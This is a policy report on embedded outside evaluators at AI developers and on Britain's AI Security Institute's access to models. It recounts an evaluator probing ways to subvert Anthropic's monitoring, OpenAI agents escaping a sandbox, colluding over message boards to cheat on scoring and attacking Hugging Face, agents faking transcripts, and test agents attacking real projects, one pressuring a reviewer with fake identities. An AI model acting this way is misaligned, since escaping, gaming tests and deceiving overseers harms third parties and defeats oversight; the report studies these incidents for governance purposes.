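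Rein also tested whether Anthropic's own models could spot such weaknesses. He gave them 32 ideas for getting round the company's controls, half good and half bad, and asked them which were which. The best model was right 59 per cent of the time, when guessing would score 50. A human researcher who worked on monitoring got about 90 per cent on a sample of 12. Rein concluded that the models had too little information about Anthropic's safeguards to subvert them effectively, and that much of his own confidence in the monitoring depended on this.

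That dependence gives evaluators their own reason for secrecy, since a detailed public report could end up in a later model's training data. Rein gave Anthropic a 26-page report, and METR applied need to know to its own employees, only some of whom saw even a redacted version. METR published more of the findings in May.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, treats the exercise as evidence that embedded evaluators can find what outsiders would miss. It quotes METR's description of one flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Rein, however, thought many of the weaknesses were easy to guess and many others were not. An outsider who guessed correctly would still have had no way to confirm it.

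During the visit, one person examined only part of the monitoring. METR did not say in its published account whether Anthropic's staff reviewed the monitors' alerts quickly enough to stop an agent. It also described no procedure for what would happen if Anthropic declined to fix something.

### Six days at OpenAI

The second assessment followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their restricted environment during an internal test of hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, to analyse what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to clear up questions and fill gaps in the data.

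METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test so that they could cheat on it.

The return visits changed the results. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit they received nearly 1,200 from a search for any agent that had used the main message board. This brought the total to about 1,300. They also learned that a word they had thought named a stage in a joint project was an agent's name. If the assessment had ended after two days as planned, they would have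 published a less complete account with at least one mistake.

Much remained out of reach:

- They could not run the main model involved. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.
- They could not search the data on OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They had to request datasets, which OpenAI then supplied.
- OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July. This left out similar message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
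- The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added by OpenAI. The list excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the planned repairs were adequate.

An investigator who has to request a dataset must first know or guess that it exists. Working in the same building does not solve this problem, and it did not solve it for the FBI detailees who lacked database access before Fort Hood. OpenAI's staff do seem to have been generous. Nine researchers spoke to the team in some depth, and the company let it run far more analysis than its usual limits allowed.

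A bigger concern is that OpenAI excluded the questions on which it had the most to lose, whether or not that was its reason. Fortune noted in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the full story, from before the attack to the days that followed, appeared only in the company's 37-page report. METR's team did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

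OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They stated at the start of the report that, except where noted, no redaction had removed anything important to their conclusions. This assurance is worth more from the investigators than it would be from OpenAI.

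METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits for the analysis. The investigators knew that a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future accidents, and they were unusually frank in writing that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions, but this pressure was the dependence that Lawrence Chan had described.

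### GovAI's proposed terms

Anthropic and OpenAI had each settled their terms for a single visit. The GovAI paper, published on 21 September, proposes standing terms that developers and evaluators would agree on beforehand. Jacob Charnock, its lead author, had also led the January paper that set out the three levels of model access. The new proposal goes beyond the model to the company's systems, staff and records:

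| Term | GovAI's proposal | The OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as internal staff who do similar risk work; the developer must give the evaluator a specific reason for any refusal | Evaluators could request data but not search for it |
| Length | Continuous, with extra investigations after serious incidents | Six days |
| Redaction | Sensitive information only, and never because a finding is unfavourable | Any non-public information beyond the scope and terms |
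| Reporting | Detailed public reports at least every three months, with a published response from the developer | One report |

Like Directive 501, the rule on refusals would make refusing take some effort and leave a record. But an evaluator could take an unresolved concern only as far as the company's board. That is a weaker remedy than an appeal to the Director of National Intelligence, because the board is responsible for the company that refused.

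Serious findings would go first to a named senior employee responsible for safety, and then to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Charnock and colleagues eventually want a government agency to be the last resort. They accept that this is hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary, because a company that fears a report to the government can decline to host evaluators.

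In exchange for broad access, the evaluators would accept close supervision. They would work on the company's devices, under rules that restrict taking copies away. The company would log what they did, monitor for unusual activity, and be able to cut off their access quickly. It could also vet them, check material before it left the building, and keep them physically away from unrelated work. Several of these ideas come from the rules for SCIFs.

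None of these controls stops an evaluator from remembering a valuable training method, so GovAI suggests a cooling-off period before an evaluator may join one of the developer's competitors. The field moves fast, and much of what evaluators remember will lose its value within a year. The paper argues that evaluators under such limits could in some respects pose less risk to trade secrets than the developer's own employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival. This argument is persuasive about know-how that people carry between jobs, but it doesn't address evaluators who sell secrets while still at work.

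The same rule makes evaluators harder to hire, and few people have the skills for the work. Too much supervision also gives readers less reason to trust the result, for example if the developer controls the evaluators' notes or insists on an escort for every query.

Developers also have a legal reason to hesitate, because anything an evaluator writes down may later become evidence. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a US court ordered it to hand over its security consultant's report. A developer that invites evaluators in creates such documents, and so takes on a legal risk that a competitor can avoid by keeping them out. The 9/11 Commission complained of a similar imbalance in penalties. GovAI argues that developers will largely have to accept the risk, because an assessment that could not uncover anything embarrassing would reassure nobody. That is right, but it is a reason to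 make assessments compulsory, so that careful companies do not bear the risk alone.

### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

GovAI takes much of its design from industries where inspectors already work on site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each American nuclear plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps examiners permanently at those with more than $500 billion in assets. Certain senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank must provide a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems.

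Banks and nuclear plants have hosted outside inspectors for decades, which is evidence against the claim that outsiders cannot work safely among valuable secrets. These precedents are less useful as a model for independence. Federal law puts the American inspectors in the building, and the bank or plant cannot ask them to leave after a bad report, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have it.

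The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, is a closer match. Its routine inspectors go to agreed points within declared sites. The host country must consent to each inspector and may send officials to accompany them. Even these limited inspections are carried out under treaties, and the agency can make some visits unannounced. AI developers have made no comparable commitment to one another or to governments.

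Permanent inspectors also get to know the people they inspect. GovAI recommends rotating evaluators or, since there are too few to rotate freely, having colleagues who do not work at the developer review their findings. The second option needs fewer evaluators, but it works only if the developer lets those colleagues see enough evidence to challenge the findings.

### The executives' promises

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, Fortune). He promised them desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops, and permissions comparable to those of the staff who assess risk internally. He described the commitment as unilateral, so it did not depend on what competitors did. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also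 pledged employee-level access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Anthropic began carrying out its promise within five weeks, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, gives more of the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic does not pay METR and cannot veto publication, though it can ask METR to remove certain categories of information. It encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with the risk team.

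Anthropic's second embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is much less independent. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture's business consists partly of helping other businesses adopt AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic would be paying the firm that evaluates it, and that Anthropic had itself said pooled or government funding would be better. The arrangement is hard to reconcile with GovAI's minimum standard that evaluators should avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess.

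OpenAI took two months to announce a narrower programme. On 16 November it published OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two are research organisations that develop tools for understanding what AI models do. Where the terms are public, they are more limited than METR's at Anthropic:

| Evaluator and host | Length | What the evaluators examine |
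|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Risks across the company, with access like the internal risk team's |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Whether models try to undermine their own controls, in training, testing and internal use |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception |

AI safety researchers said OpenAI's pilot fell far short of what the company had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different promise, made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. That promise is easier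 to keep because it does not specify employee-level access.

Mowshowitz is right about the pledge. A six-week review of one set of tests is a useful project, but employees' access isn't limited in that way. OpenAI calls the programme a first phase, and it might still grow into what Altman described.

One strength of the pilot is that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo's six staff will have "scoped rules of access", so they will not see everything, but they can tell readers what they did not see.

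### From access to evidence

An assessment could be poor even if the company is fully open. The Brookings Institution's *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises this objection and asks how anyone can make sure the new access produces useful results. When Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, it acknowledged that there were as yet no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

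The OpenAI investigation shows how hard it can be to turn access into evidence. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of word fragments, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable and whose work they found hard to check. Some activity was missing from the transcripts, and agents had faked parts of about 7 per cent of them, though only in small ways that the investigators could detect. Having more transcripts made the account more complete but harder to verify. The analysts who missed the plot against the Detroit airliner also had too much to read and imperfect tools for searching it.

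Rein's work at Anthropic suggests a partial answer. He could attack the monitoring and see what happened, so he did not have to infer from old records whether it worked. Such a test gives a clear result quickly, and another evaluator with the same access could repeat it. It suits questions about safeguards much better than questions about why an accident happened, because nobody can safely rerun an accident. Where evaluators have to rely on records, GovAI's demand that they publish their methods, evidence and uncertainties is the best available check.

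The shortage of evaluators makes this worse. METR now has staff or commitments at both Anthropic and OpenAI while still testing models before release, and GovAI warns that embedded work may draw people away from that testing.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, between Altman's pledge and the start of the pilot, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

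OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. According to Korbak, the explanation was that the way of communicating with METR had been the problem, and Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

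Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still tell them something the rules forbid. Outsiders can't settle the matter without knowing what information was shared and what the rules said about it. OpenAI also has to be able to discipline people who mishandle secrets. Teixeira's supervisors were lenient with him, and he later posted photographs of classified documents.

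The effect on other employees may not depend much on who is right. An OpenAI employee who gets a question from an evaluator now knows of three colleagues who lost their jobs in a dispute that involved an evaluator, and probably knows of nobody who lost a job for saying too little. The FBI deputy director's "career stopper" warning made agents similarly cautious before 2001. No public evidence shows whether OpenAI's staff have become more guarded, and such evidence would be hard to collect.

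Charnock and colleagues expected some of this even without dismissals, warning that staff may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators cannot see. Clear rules would help, since employees who do not know what they may say will say less than they are allowed to. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues in the risk team is a simple rule of this kind. OpenAI's November protocols have sections on discussions with employees and on resolving disputes. They will help most if they specify what an employee can tell an assessor without asking anyone first. GovAI also wants developers to promise not to sue evaluators who act in good faith, and employees who answer the evaluators' questions need similar protection.

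### Ten more people with access

The main security objection to embedded evaluators is that each one is another potential insider threat. A rough calculation shows how much each evaluator adds to the risk when many people already have access.

Suppose that 3,000 employees can reach a developer's sensitive systems. Each has the same small chance, *p*, of stealing or leaking something in a given year, people act independently, and every leak does the same harm. The expected number of leaks is then 3,000 × *p* a year. Adding ten evaluators who are as risky as employees raises it to 3,010 × *p*, an increase of a third of 1 per cent. If each evaluator is ten times as risky, the ten add as much risk as 100 employees, an increase of 3.3 per cent.

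If *p* is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 25.9 per cent with employees alone, 26.0 per cent with ten evaluators of equal risk, and 26.7 per cent with ten who are ten times as risky. These figures are illustrative, but the percentage increase in expected leaks does not depend on *p*. For the expected number of leaks to double, each of the ten evaluators would have to be 300 times as risky as an employee.

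The result depends heavily on how many people had access before. Developers do not give all their staff every secret, and some secrets may be known to only a few dozen people:

| Employees who already have access | Increase from ten evaluators of equal risk | Increase if each is ten times as risky |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 3.3% |
| 300 | 3.3% | 33% |
| 30 | 33% | 333% |

Giving ten supervised evaluators access to systems that thousands of employees use every day, such as the tools that run and monitor internal agents, adds very little risk. Telling the same ten about a training method known to 30 people could add a great deal, which strengthens the case for withholding such methods from them.

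The calculation also shows that most of the risk comes from employees. On the same day OpenAI announced the dismissals, authorities arrested one of its engineers, whom they accuse of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. TechSpot reported in October that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, and the Chinese news site ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

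Evaluators differ from employees in ways the calculation leaves out. They may be safer, because they work under closer supervision and face limits on what job they can take next. But an organisation like METR works with several developers at once, so a spy who recruited one of its staff or broke into its systems might learn secrets from more than one company. The calculation also counts only theft and leaks, not accidents, which honest testers can cause.

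## Britain's AI Security Institute in 2026: a testing accident and a block on access

In July 2026, AI agents under test at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began acting against real people on the internet. The test could have hurt people who knew nothing about it, though AISI had not leaked anyone's model. Two months later, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. AISI had no legal right to object, because it gets early access only when developers choose to grant it.

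### Access by goodwill

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, AI companies agreed that governments should test their models before release. According to an early AISI report, Britain set up the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, to put this into practice. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI still cannot compel a company to share a model, and that only legislation could change this. AISI also cannot stop a release, but its staff can tell the developer and the public if they find a dangerous flaw.

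Even so, AISI has gained a lot from companies' goodwill. It has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. AISI's testers found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. This is the best public example of what early access can achieve, because without it the testers would have found the weaknesses only once anyone could exploit them.

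In April 2026 AISI was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to judge the safety of Claude Mythos Preview. CEPA describes AISI's published evaluation as a warning that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. In its own, milder summary, AISI reports significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. AISI's testers have found ways round the safeguards of every system they have tried, although the safeguards are improving, according to a UK government summary.

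Companies have their own reasons to give AISI access to their models. They get free expert testing, and as a state body AISI can test for dangers that only people with access to national security information would recognise. Its staff also help companies to fix the problems they find. AISI also hired staff from leading AI companies, which helped to build trust.

### The accident in July

AISI tests hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that an AI agent tries to break into. In late July its staff were comparing two ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. They had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full abilities. They had also given the agents live internet access to let them download tools as a human attacker would.

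Agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations across 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then created fake identities to press the project's volunteer reviewer to accept it, but the reviewer refused. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

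Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went outside its task in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These rates are weak evidence of how the models would behave elsewhere, partly because the runs affected one another. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) reported that its model had reused a log-in token that another company's agent had left in public view.

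AISI's security staff noticed the behaviour on the morning of 28 July, when an alert showed data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Later that day AISI cut off all its users' access to the models it had been testing and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Staff responded quickly to the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had set up a system to watch the agents while they ran.

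AISI blamed several mistakes of its own. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the permitted network. Staff had not told the agents what they must not do on the internet, because earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions. They had also been slow to reconsider open internet access as the models improved. AISI had some warning, having reported a week before the accident that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. But bad instructions do not explain everything, because in some runs the agent had all it needed to solve the task properly and still targeted outsiders.

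AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and made three changes with the NCSC's help before resuming most of its testing in the week of 1 October, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes:

- Staff now have to justify giving agents internet access, and fine-grained controls limit which parts of it they can reach.
- Monitoring follows each test as it runs and can block an action that goes outside the task.
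- Designers assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the task has a legitimate solution.

AISI described these changes as a first phase, and said in August that it intended to have METR review the accident independently. Its testers also began to test for the same behaviour deliberately. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had attempted unauthorised attacks on software projects, this time in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models.

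### The same kind of accident at Irregular

Five days before AISI published its report, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins that began in the test environment of Irregular, the cybersecurity evaluator. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,006 old test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April.

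| Model | What it did | Did it stop on realising that the target was real? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company with the same name as the test's fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | No, in any of four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, then used log-ins taken from a security company | It suspected the truth early on but persuaded itself that it was in a simulation |
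| An unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes |

Anthropic is somewhat encouraged by the newest model's decision to stop, but rightly says that three separate accidents are not a controlled comparison. Two of the three victims noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but Irregular's machines did. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two organisations. Neither tested the connection before the runs began, though both could have.

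Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that one of OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website, again because its address matched the name of a fictional company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that its staff normally check such names but missed this one because the site was little known. It traces all the public disclosures to one test scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of three.

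Irregular says the problem arose in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It says nobody spotted it because a test of hacking ability fills the logs with attacks, so ordinary security software flags nearly everything the model is supposed to do. The NSA had the same difficulty telling Snowden's unauthorized activity from his normal work.

### Harm without a leak

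Developers who worry about evaluators usually worry about their own property. None of the seven dangers in the RUSI study by Hurel and colleagues involves an honest tester whose experiment injures a third party. The people at risk in July had no say in the tests and no contract with anyone involved, so neither a confidentiality agreement nor a background check on the testers would have protected them.

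The accidents came from deep access that evaluators need. A test with the filters on would have been safer, but it would have measured the filters as well as the model. The accidents are therefore a poor argument for denying outsiders access, particularly since OpenAI's own staff were running the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The danger comes from running a capable agent in a badly sealed environment, whether insiders or outsiders run it.

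Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and then set conditions for resuming them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards must agree to:

- run the tests in a sealed environment, normally with no internet connection, and check the seal before every evaluation
- have the model itself try to break out first, under close supervision
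- confirm that each task is solvable
- state the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false
- monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes out of bounds

Anthropic says it follows the same rules internally. It admitted that its spring security drive had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". OpenAI promised in August to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, when it allows internet access, and how quickly the parties tell each other about accidents. OpenAI says AISI told it about the July accident on 3 August, six days after the alert.

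Irregular argues that some tests lose their point without internet access under these conditions, because real attackers use the internet. Anthropic allows exceptions if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a model that strays, which gives the developer a say in how outsiders design their tests. That seems reasonable for an experiment that could damage other people's computers, but much less so if a developer used the same power to rule out a test it expected its model to fail.

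### The White House's request

While AISI was still rebuilding its test systems, it lost access to some of the newest models for an unrelated reason. A classified threshold determines which models fall under President Trump's June order on showing new models to the US government first (RUSI, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*). In August the administration completed a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The standards for those tests are also secret, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

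On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites an unnamed senior official, who said the US government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that this was happening "because they're American companies" and that it had been the policy for every new frontier model.

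The evidence is firmest for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, released earlier that month. Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations could use it, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September. Neither company confirmed this.

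On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that AISI would again have access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The newspaper credited private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story, relied on the Telegraph's report, and neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had responded to Reuters. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, which is the time between the press reports of the block and of its reversal, but the gap for Mythos 5.1 was longer.

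AISI has tested new American models since then. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 2 December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range AISI had built.

The official's reason is a serious one, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws endangers everyone who has not yet repaired them. Anthropic had used the same reasoning when it gave Mythos Preview to selected companies first. But this does not mean AISI had to wait. In April 2024 the British and American institutes signed an agreement to test models jointly and share access to them, and that December they published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 carried out before its release. Putting the Americans first can therefore have been the rule for only part of the time AISI has existed.

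AISI is also not an obvious weak point. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, told the Guardian that the AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. He may be biased in favour of his old employer, but a spy who can steal a model from its developer has little need to target AISI.

### A veto over somebody else's model

The White House's request affected AISI much as an intelligence agency's originator control affects a foreign partner. An ally that was used to receiving sensitive material stopped getting it because of a decision in Washington. Britain shares intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes alliance, and in August Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up AISI, had called its partnership with the US government "very robust". Like any ally refused a report, Britain had no tribunal to appeal to and had to rely on persuasion.

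The two cases differ most in who holds the veto. Under originator control, it belongs to the agency that collected the information. With Mythos 5.1, the White House described what it wanted as a request, but it was overriding Anthropic, which had built the model. Anthropic said it was working with the government to expand access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

Anthropic had good reason to treat it as more than that. In June, an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had led the company to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. The order covered every foreign national, including those Anthropic employed. After that, a company would think carefully before turning down a White House request.

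Originator control also comes with published grounds, a deadline and written reasons, at least for American agencies. The September request became public only through a leak, relied on secret standards, and had no announced end date.

Finally, an ally that receives an intelligence report mainly uses it to protect itself, but AISI's testing also helps the model's developer, as it did when AISI found the weaknesses in GPT-5. Keeping a model from AISI therefore deprives the developer and later users of whatever AISI would have found. Nobody knows whether it would have found anything serious in September's models, and testing them after release would be too late to protect the first users.

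### Whether access should be a legal right

The September request strengthened the case for putting AISI's access into law. An institute that can lose its access at short notice cannot reliably plan its work, and it has reason to avoid offending the companies it tests. AISI has not obviously held back, since its account of the July accident named the models involved and gave the number of actions each had taken. But its access still depends on the companies, which may have more to hide in future.

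The EU's AI Act shows what a legal right of access could look like. Articles 91 and 92 let the EU's AI Office demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models, either itself or through independent experts. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the secret American threshold. It also argues that without a common standard, companies have to negotiate alone with each government, which makes them easier to pressure. If British law required access, a company could tell Washington that it had to show Britain its model.

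The main argument for leaving access voluntary is that companies show more to a body they trust. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. AISI has no power to punish them, and it has received unreleased models with their filters switched off. A law would have to specify what companies must provide, and some would then provide only that. The EU's difficulties with the word "appropriate" suggest officials would struggle to write a better minimum.

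The July accident supports this side too. Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests and made testers accept stricter rules before it resumed them. A company with an unconditional duty to hand over its model could not have done that. But this is more an argument for writing security conditions into the law, including a right to pause after an accident, than against having a law.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather reduce AISI's dependence on early access. They want the institute to help certify British testing firms and to lead research on verifying claims about AI. Both are worthwhile, but neither would have found the weaknesses in GPT-5 before its release, and nor would the government's own plans. In October Narayan was preparing to say that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, but the amendments he planned to announce would require operators of critical infrastructure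 to report security breaches involving AI.

A reserve power to compel access seems the best compromise. AISI would go on working by agreement and use the power only if a company refused. Companies would have less reason to fear a body that rarely used its power, and AISI could worry less about being refused access.

Such a law would help if a company decided against sharing a model, but much less if the US government did. If Lutnick's order and a British duty to share had applied to the same model, Anthropic would have had to break one country's law or keep the model out of Britain. Only the two governments can prevent that conflict. The 2024 agreement between their institutes promised shared access to models, but it did not stop the White House in September. A stronger agreement would have to bind the White House and either set a deadline for American testers to finish or let both institutes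 test at the same time, as they did with o1.
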